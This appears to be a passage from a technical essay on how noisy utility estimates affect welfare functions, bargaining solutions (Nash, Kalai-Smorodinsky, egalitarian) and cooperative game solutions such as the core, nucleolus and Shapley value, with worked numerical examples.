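With p = 1/2 and equal weights, the bound is 0.80 at η = 0.01 and 0.08 at η = 0.0001, compared with 0.04 and 0.0004 for the average. So these functions satisfy an approximate version of strong Pareto optimality, but they need far more accurate estimates than the average does.

The average is stable, but it ignores inequality. It ranks (0.50, 0.50) no higher than (0.10, 0.90), so it fails a strict version of the transfer principle, under which some transfer from the best-off group to the worst-off must *raise* welfare. There is also a moral argument for p ≤ 0. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much utility from resources that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Cousins points out that requiring welfare to fall to zero whenever any group's utility does would discourage this, and only p ≤ 0 meets that requirement. Accepting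 this argument means giving up strict monotonicity at zero.

Some welfare functions outside the power-mean family combine stability, strict monotonicity and a preference for equality. *Gini social welfare* is a weighted sum of the sorted utilities, with the largest weight on the lowest utility. Cousins and colleagues prove that an error of η changes it by at most η. If all its weights are positive, every gain raises it, and the argument for weighted sums gives approximate strong Pareto optimality with a tolerance of 2η divided by the smallest weight. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and η = 0.01, the tolerance is 0.06, and the rule correctly picks H over J.

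Gini welfare does not satisfy independence of unconcerned agents. With weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, the ranking of utilities (0.20, 0.50) and (0.30, 0.33) for two people can depend on a third person's utility, even though that utility is the same under both options. The second option ranks higher if the third person is at 0, but the first ranks higher if the third person is at 1.

Cousins instead proposes minimising malfare, a power mean of *losses* with p ≥ 1. With losses defined as 1 − u_i and p = 2, malfare is the root mean square of the shortfalls from a perfect score. An error of η changes it by at most η, every gain reduces it, and it is lower for (0.50, 0.50) than for (0.10, 0.90). But gains to groups already close to a perfect score reduce it very little. By an argument like the one above, a group could miss a harmless gain of up to √(4η/w_j), which is 0.28 for η = 0.01 and equal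 weights.

### The case for Nash welfare

The bad examples all involve utilities close to zero. Cousins and colleagues emphasise that the slope of Nash welfare is infinite only at zero, so the estimates still converge elsewhere, though perhaps slowly. If every utility and every estimate is at least 0.1, an error of η changes Nash welfare by less than 1.9η, for any number of groups and any weights. (The slopes add up to the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of 1/u_i, which Specht's inequality limits.) With a lower bound of 0.01 instead, the factor rises to about 8.3. In the running example no utility is below 0.10, and B's lead over C in Nash welfare is 0.22, so an η of 0.01 can't change the winner.

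Nash welfare also has an advantage over the average when the groups' utilities are on different scales. If careless answers halve one group's estimated utilities, they also halve its influence on the average. Under Nash welfare, they shrink every option's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, provided the zero point is right.

*Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) studies a form of Nash welfare that is easy to learn. It takes the geometric mean across rounds instead of across groups, as if a different person arrived in each round. After T rounds, the regret shrinks as 1/√T up to a logarithmic factor, the same guarantee as for the average. This is possible because a learner can keep the expected reward in every round above zero by picking uniformly at random among the k actions, which gives at least 1/k of the best action's expected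 reward. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a bound for negative p with a similar dependence on T, but with a factor that grows exponentially in |p|.

One could also replace the geometric mean with the plain product of utilities, which is Lipschitz continuous and has the same maximiser when weights are equal and utilities are fixed. *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (2022) uses this to get a total regret that grows only as √T. But the change mostly affects the units in which regret is measured. With ten people, a product of 0.01 corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.63, so an error of 0.01 in the product can separate a good option from one with a welfare of 0. A system that optimises estimated products also makes the same choices as before, including J over H, where the regret in the product is only 0.009.

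A floor under the utilities does change the choices. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) uses a "smooth" Nash welfare that adds a constant ℓ to each utility before multiplying, because the ordinary version is very sensitive to people who receive nothing. With ℓ = 0.1, an error of η changes the geometric mean by less than 2η. Every gain raises welfare, even if somebody has zero utility, and with the estimates above the system picks H. If nobody would lose by switching from the system's choice to another option, group j could gain at most 2η(1 + ℓ)/(ℓ·w_j) from the switch. For ℓ = 0.1 this is 22η/w_j, which is eleven times the bound for the average but still shrinks in proportion to η.

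The floor also changes how the rule ranks options. Ordinary Nash welfare ranks (0.10, 0.10) above (0, 1), because it ranks any option that leaves someone at zero below every option that doesn't. Any ℓ above 0.0125 reverses that ranking. Cousins shows that as the added constant grows, every power mean approaches the utilitarian average once we subtract the constant again. A larger floor therefore makes the rule more stable by giving the worst-off less priority.

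A floor can instead replace every utility below 0.1 with 0.1, but then a rise from 0 to 0.09 does not change measured welfare. Adding a constant ℓ avoids this but makes the ranking depend on the units, since doubling all utilities without doubling ℓ can change which option wins.

A developer who learns utilities from pairwise comparisons must choose a zero point for each group, because comparisons reveal only differences in utility. Bargaining theory uses the disagreement point as the zero. Without a disagreement point, it is common to set each group's least preferred option to 0 and its favourite to 1. Nash welfare then gives a score of 0 to any option that is some group's last choice, and it is least stable for options whose utility to some group is close to 0.

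## Bargaining solutions when the feasible set is estimated

Bargaining theory measures each party's utility relative to the *disagreement point*, which is what everyone gets if the parties fail to agree. The parties can usually also agree on lotteries over outcomes. Under these conditions, maximising Nash welfare is much more stable than it is on a finite menu, but small changes in the estimated utilities can still abruptly change the leximin solution.

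### Four solutions

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set S and a disagreement point d. S contains every combination of utilities that the parties can reach by agreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists the usual assumptions that S is closed, bounded and convex (because lotteries are available), and that some agreement makes everyone better off than d. S is also assumed to be *comprehensive*, meaning that the parties can throw utility away, so if x is feasible, every point between d and x is feasible too.

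A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one point from S. A party's gain is its utility minus its utility at d.

- The *Nash* solution maximises the product of the gains.
- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky* solution starts from each party's best outcome, the most it can get without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point. It gives every party the same fraction of its best possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible.
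- The *egalitarian* solution gives every party the same gain, as large as possible.
- The *lexicographic egalitarian* solution applies leximin to the gains. Driesen (2016), in *Truncated Leximin solutions*, builds it in steps: raise all gains together until some party can't go higher, fix that party's gain, and continue with the others.

Suppose d = (0, 0), option P is worth (1, 0) and option Q is worth (1, 2). With lotteries and free disposal, the feasible set is a rectangle with sides 1 and 2. The egalitarian solution picks (1, 1), while the other three pick the corner (1, 2), which is Q.

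### Strong and weak optimality

The egalitarian choice of (1, 1) is only weakly Pareto optimal, because party 2 could get 1 more without party 1 getting less. The lexicographic version always picks a strongly Pareto optimal point. So does the Nash solution, because all the gains it selects are positive, and raising one without lowering another would raise their product.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is strongly optimal for two parties, but Roth (1979), in *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games*, showed that this can fail with three or more. Suppose two options are worth (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each party's best outcome is 1, so the solution must give all three the same payoff, which can be at most 0.5. But an even lottery between the two options is worth (0.5, 0.5, 1), which is better for party 3 and no worse for the others.

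Roth also proved that no strongly optimal solution for three or more parties can keep the other properties that characterise the two-party version. Adding a third option worth (1, 1, 0) to the example makes the problem symmetric, so a symmetric and strongly optimal solution must pick (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). The new option doesn't change anyone's best outcome, and one of the properties requires that enlarging the feasible set in this way hurts nobody. Party 3 must therefore have received at most 2/3 in the original problem, but every strongly optimal point of that problem gives party 3 exactly 1.

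A lexicographic version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution restores strong optimality. *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2016) characterises a weighted family of such rules. In the two-option example, the lexicographic solution picks (0.5, 0.5, 1), but it is also unstable. Suppose we add a useless option with true utilities (0.50, 0.50, 0) and estimated utilities (0.51, 0.51, 0). Under the estimates, a lottery that includes this option gives everyone about 0.505. The solution picks that lottery, and party 3's true utility falls from 1 to about 0.505.

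Strong and weak optimality coincide if S is *strictly comprehensive*. *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* (Carvalho, 2021) defines this to mean that whenever a feasible point x' is at least as good as x for everyone and better for someone, some feasible point is better than x for *everyone*. A point that isn't strongly optimal therefore isn't weakly optimal either. With two parties, this means the edge of S has no vertical or horizontal stretches. On such sets the egalitarian solution is strongly optimal and equals its lexicographic version.

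The condition suits problems like dividing money, where a party can always pass on what it gives up, but it fits most menus poorly. With two parties and free disposal, it fails whenever one party's best outcome gives the other any gain. In the running example, group 2's best option is C, worth (0.20, 1.00). Throwing away group 1's utility gives (0, 1.00), which is worse than C for group 1. But no point is better than (0, 1.00) for both groups, because group 2 can't get more than 1.

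### One overestimated option

Suppose the system estimates P at (1.02, 0) instead of (1, 0) and estimates Q correctly, so η = 0.02. The vertical edge of the rectangle becomes a line from (1.02, 0) to (1, 2).

| Solution | Choice with exact utilities | Choice on the estimates | True utilities of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (1, 2) | (1.00, 1.96) | (1, 1.96) |
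| Egalitarian | (1, 1) | (1.01, 1.01) | (1, 1.01) |
| Lexicographic egalitarian | (1, 2) | (1.01, 1.01) | (1, 1.01) |

On the sloping edge, party 1's utility is 1.02 − 0.01y when party 2 gets y. The product y(1.02 − 0.01y) is still rising at y = 2, so the Nash solution stays at Q. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their best outcomes, which are now 1.02 and 2, so 1.02 − 0.01y = 0.51y and y ≈ 1.96.

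The lexicographic egalitarian solution first raises both gains to about 1.01, as the egalitarian solution does. If the edge were vertical, it could then raise party 2's gain to 2 without lowering party 1's. Because the edge slopes, any further gain for party 2 appears to lower party 1's, so the solution stops there. In effect it replaces Q with a roughly even lottery between P and Q, which reduces party 2's gain by 0.99 without increasing party 1's. An estimate of (1.0001, 0) for P would have the same effect, so the jump doesn't shrink with the error.

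Underestimating P is harmless if the system allows free disposal, because throwing away utility from Q restores the whole rectangle. Without free disposal, estimating P as (0.98, 0) would put the egalitarian solution at about (0.99, 0.99), although Q is better for both parties. Kıbrıs notes that the egalitarian solution can violate even weak optimality on sets that aren't comprehensive. A developer who builds the feasible set from estimated options should therefore include the points below them.

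### What the continuity theorems cover

The usual measure of the distance between two feasible sets is the *Hausdorff distance*, which is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. If every estimated utility is within η of the truth, so is the expected utility of every lottery, and the estimated and true sets are at most η apart when the distance between two points is the largest difference in any party's utility. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, says that a sequence of problems converges if the feasible sets converge in Hausdorff distance and the disagreement points converge too. A solution is continuous if, whenever a sequence of problems converges, the solution's choices converge to its choice for the limit problem.

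Jansen and Tijs (1983), in *Continuity of bargaining solutions*, study which well-known solutions have this property. One of their results concerns the weighted Nash solutions for two parties, which maximise

(gain of party 1)^w · (gain of party 2)^(1−w).

Jansen and Tijs proved that these solutions are continuous for every w strictly between 0 and 1, as reported in *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions* (de Koster, Peters and colleagues, 1983). At w = 1, the solution maximizes party 1's payoff and breaks ties by maximizing party 2's. This rule and its mirror image at w = 0 are both discontinuous.

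In the rectangle, the rule at w = 1 picks Q. If P is estimated at (1.02, 0), the rule picks P, and party 2 gets 0 instead of 2. At w = 1, any overestimate of P's first coordinate has this effect, however small. With the estimate of 1.02, the solution stays at Q for w up to about 0.98. Above that, party 2 gets 102(1 − w), which is 1.02 at w = 0.99. The solution at w = 0.99 stays at Q if the overestimate is no more than about 0.010.

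De Koster and colleagues prove that a two-party solution satisfies the following four conditions only if it belongs to this family, including the two extremes:

- *individual rationality*: nobody does worse than at the disagreement point;
- strong Pareto optimality;
- *scale invariance*: changing the units or the zero of a party's utility doesn't change the agreement;
- *contraction independence*: removing options that the solution didn't pick doesn't change its choice.

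Adding continuity to the list therefore excludes just the two extremes, in which one party decides everything.

*Continuity Properties of Bargaining Solutions* (Salonen, 1996) compares Hausdorff, Kuratowski and Pareto continuity. Kuratowski convergence is defined by individual points, rather than by the largest distance between sets as in Hausdorff convergence. Every point in the limit set must be a limit of points from the sets in the sequence, and no point outside it may be a limit of points from infinitely many of those sets. The two kinds of convergence are equivalent for closed sets inside a fixed box, such as utilities between 0 and 1, but can differ for unbounded sets. Kuratowski continuity has a major role in Salonen's axiomatic characterisation of the Nash solution.

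Pareto continuity, in its usual form, is weaker because it requires the solution to converge only when the sets of strongly optimal points also converge. In the rectangle, Q is the only strongly optimal point, but for every overestimate of P, however small, the whole sloping edge is strongly optimal. The jump of the lexicographic egalitarian solution therefore doesn't count as a violation, even though party 2 loses 0.99.

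*Proportional* solutions fix the ratio between the parties' gains; the egalitarian solution, for example, makes the gains equal. Earlier characterisations of these solutions assumed continuity, but Carvalho shows that on strictly comprehensive sets it follows from four other axioms. These include contraction independence and a monotonicity condition, under which enlarging the feasible set doesn't hurt party i if it leaves unchanged what the others could get with i at zero.

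The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the feasible sets converge to S but the choices don't converge to the choice from S.

1. Carvalho constructs two nearly identical sets, a larger one and a smaller one. By contraction independence, the choice from the larger set is the original choice from S. The choice from the smaller set is a different point on the edge of S.
2. By monotonicity, nobody does worse in the larger set than in the smaller one. Since the two choices differ, somebody does better.
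3. Strict comprehensiveness then implies that some point of S is better for *everyone* than the choice from the smaller set. But that choice is on the edge of S, where it is weakly optimal, so no such point exists.

The last step fails for the rectangle, and Carvalho gives a discontinuous rule that satisfies the same four axioms on sets that are merely comprehensive. One version gives party 1 its best outcome and party 2 90% of that amount, if this is feasible. Otherwise, it sets party 2's amount at 10% of party 1's and raises both as far as possible. In the rectangle, it picks (1, 0.9). If P is estimated at (1.02, 0), the 90% option is narrowly infeasible, so the rule picks about (1.02, 0.10) instead.

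Even when the true set is strictly comprehensive, the lexicographic egalitarian solution can jump, because estimation error can make a sloping edge parallel to an axis. If P were truly worth (1.01, 0), the edge would slope and the solution would give each party about 1.005. An estimate of (1, 0) makes the edge vertical and moves the solution to Q. The jump does little harm here, since party 1 loses about 0.005 and party 2 gains almost 1. If party 1's true utilities for P and Q differ by more than 2η, the estimated edge slopes the same way as the true one and the jump can't occur.

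### How far the solutions can move

Continuity guarantees that the choice converges, but it doesn't determine how fast. The bounds below assume that the disagreement point is known to be (0, 0) and that every utility estimate is within η of the true value.

The egalitarian solution maximizes the smallest gain, so the equal gain it finds is off by at most η. The estimate of each party's utility from the chosen lottery may be off by another η, so each party's true utility is within 2η of what the exact solution would give.

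For two parties, similar reasoning shows that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes party i's true utility by at most

2η(1 + a_i/a_min),

where a_i is the party's true best outcome and a_min is the smaller of the two. In the rectangle with η = 0.02, the bound for party 2 is 0.12, compared with an actual change of 0.04. Both solutions are Lipschitz continuous, if the best outcomes are not close to zero.

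The Nash solution was the most stable in the rectangle, but it can move much further in other feasible sets. Suppose one option gives the two parties utilities of (0.50, 0.50) and another gives them (0.57, 0.43). With exact utilities, the Nash solution picks the first option. If the first option's utilities are estimated as (0.49, 0.49), it picks the second outright, so an error of 0.01 changes each party's true utility by 0.07. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution picks a lottery between the two options before and after the error, and neither party's true utility changes by more than 0.005.

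In examples like this, an error of η can move the Nash solution by about √(η/2). It can't do much worse than that. Let g_1 and g_2 be the true gains at the exact Nash solution. Since S is convex, every feasible pair of gains (y_1, y_2) satisfies

y_1/g_1 + y_2/g_2 ≤ 2.

If the system picks y instead, the product of the estimated gains at y must be at least as large as the estimated product at the exact solution. Together, the two conditions imply that party i's true utility changes by at most 2g_i·√(η/g_min), where g_min is the smaller of g_1 and g_2 and exceeds η. In the last example, this bound is 0.14. The Nash solution is therefore Hölder continuous with exponent one half, so reducing the possible change to a tenth requires estimates a hundred times as precise.

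That is still far better than estimating the value of Nash welfare, where the power could be as low as the smallest weight. Convexity keeps the Nash solution away from the region near zero where the geometric mean is so sensitive. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, discusses the relevant property, *midpoint domination*: with two parties, each gets at least half of its best possible gain. It follows from the inequality above, because party 1's best outcome a_1 must satisfy a_1/g_1 ≤ 2. (This is no help if a party's best possible gain is itself tiny.)

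The same inequality, applied to the estimates, shows that if the Nash solution gives the parties estimated gains of ŷ_1 and ŷ_2, party 2 can gain at most ŷ_2/ŷ_1 for each unit that party 1 loses. By the earlier bound for properly efficient options, a switch that lowers neither party's true utility can then raise party 2's by at most 2η(1 + ŷ_2/ŷ_1). So when two parties have substantial and comparable gains, the Nash solution is approximately Pareto optimal in the strong form, even on sets like the rectangle where the exact strong and weak forms differ.

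### Errors in scale and curvature

Some estimation errors multiply all of one party's utilities by the same factor. Kıbrıs's example is a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff rate t between 0 and 1. The union's utility is 1 − t, the country's is t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. All four solutions pick t = 1/2. If the system doubles the union's utilities by mistake, the Nash solution still picks 1/2, as maximizing Nash welfare would. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also still picks 1/2, because multiplying a party's utilities by a constant doesn't change the fraction of its best possible gain that it gets at each tariff rate.

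The egalitarian solution requires 2(1 − t) = t, so t = 2/3 and the union's true utility falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the system halved the union's utilities instead, the solution would be t = 1/3 and the union would get 2/3. Careless answers would therefore help a group here, although they reduce its influence on an average. Even a 10% overstatement of the union's utilities would lower its true utility by about 0.024.

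Scale invariance doesn't protect against errors in the *shape* of a utility function. Suppose the country's true utility is t but the estimate is √t, which is what a more risk-averse country would have. The Nash solution then gives the country t = 1/3 and the other three give it about 0.38, all less than the 1/2 it would get if the estimate were correct. De Koster and colleagues prove that under every two-party solution satisfying their four conditions, making one party's utility function more concave never hurts the other party. Kıbrıs points out that this gives the parties a reason to misreport. Under the Nash solution, each party does best by declaring the least concave utility function consistent with its ranking of the options, so some errors of shape may be deliberate.

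### Overestimated best outcomes

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends directly on each party's best outcome, even if nobody would agree to it. If the system estimates P at (1.5, 0), party 1's best outcome appears to be 1.5, and the solution moves to estimated payoffs of about (1.13, 1.50). Party 1 actually still gets 1, and party 2 falls from 2 to 1.5. The Nash solution stays at Q until party 1's estimated payoff at P exceeds 2.

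The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, and this bias grows with the noise. A group about which the developer has little data can therefore appear to have better outcomes available, which can tilt the solution towards that group.

The Nash solution resists these errors because of contraction independence, which is also its most criticised property. The objection, which Driesen traces to R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957, is that a party's best outcome ought to affect what it can reasonably demand. If two parties divide one unit of utility, the Nash solution gives each of them 0.5. If party 2 can no longer get more than 0.5 under any agreement, the Nash solution still gives each 0.5, although party 2's prospects have become much worse. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead gives party 1 0.67 and party 2 0.33. Anyone who finds that change fair has to accept some sensitivity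 to errors in estimating the best outcomes.

### A mistaken disagreement point

All four solutions depend on the disagreement point. Suppose two parties divide one unit of utility and would both get 0 without an agreement, but the system estimates that party 1 would get 0.10. The Nash solution then maximises (x − 0.10)(1 − x), where x is party 1's utility, and picks (0.55, 0.45). The other three solutions pick the same split, so party 2 loses 0.05, half the error.

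In the rectangle, the same mistake changes only the egalitarian choice, which goes from (1, 1) to (1, 0.90). The other solutions stay at Q because Q gives both parties their best outcomes. In general, if each coordinate of the disagreement point is off by at most r, each party's utility under the egalitarian solution changes by at most 2r.

Random errors don't always average out. In *Stability, Fairness and random walks in the bargaining problem*, Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017) shift the disagreement point by a small distance r in a random direction. In their example, party 1 can get at most 1, party 2 can get at most 1 − x/2 when party 1 gets x, and the disagreement point is (0.2, 0.1). The Nash solution picks (1, 0.5), a corner of the feasible set. Shifts that favour party 1 can't raise its utility above 1, but shifts against it lower its utility, so party 1 loses about 0.35r on average.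 The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution picks a point on a straight part of the edge, about (0.73, 0.63), where errors in opposite directions nearly cancel and party 1's average loss is only about 0.115r². For r = 0.05, the average losses are about 0.018 and 0.0003, although any single shift can move either solution by an amount proportional to r.

If the system can't tell which of several disagreement points is correct, it might try to protect every party against the worst case. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, judge a solution by each party's lower gain across two possible disagreement points. They call the solution *maximin efficient* if no other pair of feasible outcomes, one for each disagreement point, would raise this lower gain for everyone. They prove that, on strictly comprehensive sets, a solution is maximin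 efficient exactly when it is Pareto optimal and changing the disagreement point never raises one party's gain while lowering another's. The egalitarian solution is maximin efficient because it always gives all parties equal gains.

When the disagreement point is uncertain, the Nash solution can guarantee each party a smaller gain than the Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian solution. Suppose that when party 1 gets utility x, party 2 can get at most the smaller of 1 − x/2 and 2 − 2x, and that the disagreement point is either (0, 0.6) or (0.6, 0). The Nash solution gives gains over the disagreement point of (0.40, 0.20) in the first case and (0.20, 0.40) in the second, so it guarantees each party only 0.20. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution guarantees each party about 0.21, and the egalitarian solution about 0.27.

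A developer can reduce this uncertainty by including "no agreement" among the options that people compare. The answers then give each party's gains to within 2η. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions need no further information, but the egalitarian solution and its lexicographic version still need a common scale for the parties' gains.

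## The core, the nucleolus and the Shapley value with noisy coalition values

The bargaining solutions assume that nobody gains anything unless the whole group agrees, but smaller groups can often gain by cooperating on their own. Three hospitals might pool their records to train a diagnostic model, but any two of them could also do so without the third, and a fair division of the benefits should reflect that.

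A *cooperative game* assigns every coalition S (any subset of the players) a value v(S), which is what its members can secure without anyone else's help. In the standard version, the members can divide this value among themselves in any way, like money. The problem is how to divide v(N), the value of the whole group N. Player i's share is x_i, and coalition S's combined share is x(S).

In this section, η is the largest error in any coalition's value. If a system computes these values by adding up its estimates of the members' utilities, the errors can add up too. Ten estimates that are each off by 0.01 can produce an error of 0.10 in a coalition's value.

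### What each solution asks for

- The *core* contains every division of v(N) that gives each coalition at least its value, so x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S. No group would do better by leaving.
- The *ε-core* relaxes this by a tolerance. Every coalition other than N must get at least v(S) − ε.
- The *least core* is the ε-core for the smallest ε at which any division qualifies. A negative ε means that every coalition gets more than its value.
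- The *nucleolus* looks at each coalition's surplus, x(S) − v(S), and applies leximin to the whole list.
- The *Shapley value* pays each player their average contribution. Imagine the players joining one at a time in random order. Each receives, on average, the amount by which their arrival raises the value of the coalition.

Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, describe the core as a notion of group fairness. The least core applies maximin to coalitions instead of people. The Shapley value rewards individual contributions and may leave a coalition with less than it could get alone, which the core does not allow.

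*The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) gives an example in which all three players together can secure 42. Players 1 and 2 can secure 20, players 1 and 3 can secure 30, and players 2 and 3 can secure 40. No player can secure anything alone.

| Division | Shares | Surplus of {1, 2} | Surplus of {1, 3} | Surplus of {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | (14, 14, 14) | 8 | −2 | −12 |
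| Shapley value | (9, 14, 19) | 3 | −2 | −7 |
| Nucleolus | (4, 14, 24) | −2 | −2 | −2 |

No division satisfies all three pairs here, so the core is empty. The nucleolus spreads the shortfall evenly across the pairs, which leaves player 1 with less.

### How the core can vanish

Suppose three players share 1, each pair can secure 2/3 and a single player can secure nothing. A core division must satisfy

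x_1 + x_2 ≥ 2/3, x_1 + x_3 ≥ 2/3, x_2 + x_3 ≥ 2/3.

The left sides add up to 2 because each share appears twice, and the right sides also add up to 2. All three conditions must therefore hold with equality, and only the equal split is in the core. If each pair's value rises by any a > 0, the right sides add up to 2 + 3a and the core is empty. The equal split then gives each pair only a less than its value, so it is in the ε-core for ε = a.

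The estimated core can be empty even if a developer has a lot of data. If the errors in the three pair values are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the estimated core is empty half the time, however small the errors are.

If the estimates converge to the true values, and divisions chosen from the estimated cores also converge, their limit is in the true core, because each inequality x(S) ≥ v̂(S) carries over to the limit. Core divisions stay within fixed bounds, so some subsequence of them must converge. A limit of games with nonempty cores therefore has a nonempty core. *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) describes the games with a nonempty core as a closed convex polyhedron. A game on the boundary has a nonempty core, but some games arbitrarily close to it have empty cores. The three-player game with pairs worth 2/3 is one of these boundary games.

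*On the closest balanced game* (2026) proposes replacing a game whose estimated core is empty with the nearest game whose core is nonempty. In the three-player game where each pair's value is overestimated by a, this correction lowers each pair's value by a if the total is held fixed, and so recovers the equal split. Projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, so the correction doesn't magnify errors in the coalition values.

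### Bounds for the core and the Shapley value

Suppose the total v(N) is known and x is in the estimated core. Then for every coalition

x(S) ≥ v̂(S) ≥ v(S) − η,

so x is in the true η-core. When the estimated core is empty, the developer can use the estimated η-core. It contains every true core division, so it's nonempty whenever the true core is, and everything in it is in the true 2η-core. The least core has a similar guarantee. Its smallest workable ε changes by at most η, so a division from the estimated least core leaves no coalition more than 2η further below its value than the true least core would. This is maximin's bound again.

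If the total is also uncertain, the system may allocate more than is available. When v(N) is η lower than estimated, taking η/n from each of the n players reduces any smaller coalition's total by less than η, so a division from the estimated core is still in the true 2η-core after this adjustment.

A division is in the true core if it gives every coalition at least η more than its *estimated* value. With pairs worth 0.60 instead of 2/3, the equal split gives each pair a surplus of about 0.067. It therefore meets this condition for any η up to about 0.033 and stays in the estimated core for any η up to about 0.067.

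For the Shapley value, each contribution is a difference v(S ∪ i) − v(S), and the estimate of that difference is off by at most 2η. The Shapley value averages these differences, so each share is also off by at most 2η, however many players there are. (If the total is exact, the bound improves slightly to 2η(1 − 1/n), because a player who joins first or last has only one uncertain value in the difference.)

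Linearity is another advantage of the Shapley value when coalition values are noisy. The shares for the sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each game, so the error in the shares is the Shapley value of the errors in the coalition values. If those errors average out to zero, so do the errors in the shares. Yan and Procaccia doubt that linearity is essential for scoring data or features, and they note that the least core satisfies the other usual axioms once a tie-breaking rule selects its most equal division.

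### Which core division to pick

In the η-core, no coalition falls short of its value by more than η, but individual shares can still move. If the true core is nonempty, Alan Hoffman's 1952 theorem on linear inequalities implies that every division in the estimated core lies within a constant times η of the true core, where the constant depends only on the number of players. So the core changes gradually as long as it is nonempty, but the division that a rule picks from it may jump.

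Kumabe and Yoshida (2024), in *Lipschitz Continuous Allocations for Optimization Games*, discuss a rule of this kind for sharing the cost of a power grid. Suppose a line to the power plant costs 0.99 from facility a and 1.00 from facility b, and a link between the facilities costs 0.10. The cheapest grid uses a's line and the link. Under the rule, which Charles Bird proposed in 1976, each facility pays for the connection leading from it towards the plant, so a pays 0.99 and b pays 0.10. If the system estimates a's line at 1.01, the cheapest grid uses b's line instead, so b pays 1.00 and a pays 0.10. Each division is in the core of the game defined by the costs used to compute it. Under the Shapley value, a's share is 0.54 with the correct costs and 0.555 with the estimate.

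Sometimes the core contains only one division, so there is no choice to make. In another example from Kumabe and Yoshida, an odd number n of tennis players stand in a row, and any two neighbours can team up for a prize of 1. The only core division gives 1 to each player in an even position and nothing to the others. If the prizes for the first and last pairs drop to 0, the only core division gives 1 to each player in an odd position, except the two at the ends, and nothing to the others. A total change of 2 in the prizes changes the shares by a total of n − 2.

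No player's share is off by more than the error in a single prize, although the changes can add up across players. If the two prizes drop by 0.01, each of the n − 2 players between the ends gains or loses 0.01. With 101 players, these changes add up to 0.99.

Kumabe and Yoshida limit the total movement by accepting a weaker guarantee. Their rule for this kind of game guarantees every coalition just under half its value, and the total change in shares is at most a fixed multiple of the total change in prizes, regardless of n. The multiple grows as the guarantee approaches half. For the Shapley value, the corresponding multiple is 2 when players share the cost of a grid, but it grows at least in proportion to log n in some pairing games.

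### The nucleolus does not jump

David Schmeidler, who introduced the nucleolus in 1969, proved that it is continuous in the coalition values, and Elon Kohlberg showed in 1971 that it is also piecewise linear in them. The nucleolus is continuous even though it is leximin applied to coalitions, and leximin was discontinuous on finite menus and in bargaining.

Both results follow from Kohlberg's test. A collection of coalitions is *balanced* if we can give each coalition a positive weight so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. For example, the three pairs in a three-player game are balanced, with a weight of 1/2 each. A division is the nucleolus exactly when, for every cutoff, the coalitions whose surplus is at or below the cutoff, if there are any, form a balanced collection.

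Now let the estimates converge to the true values.

1. There are only finitely many ways to rank the coalitions by surplus, so some ranking recurs infinitely often along the sequence of estimated nucleoli.
2. In the limit, coalitions that had different surpluses may tie, but they can't change places. The coalitions below any cutoff in the limit were therefore also the coalitions below some cutoff along the way.
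3. Those collections were balanced. Whether a collection is balanced depends only on who belongs to which coalition, and not on the values, so the limit passes Kohlberg's test for the true game.
4. Every game has exactly one nucleolus, so the limit must be the true one.

For a fixed ranking, the shares solve a set of linear equations in the coalition values, so the nucleolus is piecewise linear. *On the regions of linearity for the nucleolus and their computation* (1983) studies the boundaries between the pieces. Because there are finitely many pieces, the nucleolus is Lipschitz continuous, with a constant that depends on the number of players. Tijs, Patrone and colleagues survey results of this type in *Continuity properties of solution concepts for cooperative games* (1987) and add new ones for the least core and other solution concepts.

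In the three-player game with pairs worth 2/3, suppose the system overestimates the value of players 1 and 2 together by 0.03. The core becomes empty. The nucleolus moves from the equal split to about (0.343, 0.343, 0.313), and the Shapley value to about (0.338, 0.338, 0.323).

Leximin behaves so differently here because errors can't change the rate at which one player's loss becomes another's gain. In the bargaining example with the rectangle, an overestimate tilted a vertical edge, which made it seem that party 2 could gain only if party 1 lost something. In a cooperative game with money, one unit less for player 1 is always one unit more for somebody else. Errors in v(S) move the boundaries of the constraints without tilting them. This protection would be lost if the system also had to estimate how much a unit is worth to each player. Iñarra and colleagues describe the attempts to extend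 the nucleolus to games without such one-for-one transfers as somewhat problematic.

### Learning from a sample of coalitions

All of these bounds assume an estimate for every coalition. With 100 players there are about 10^30 coalitions, so a developer can examine only a sample.

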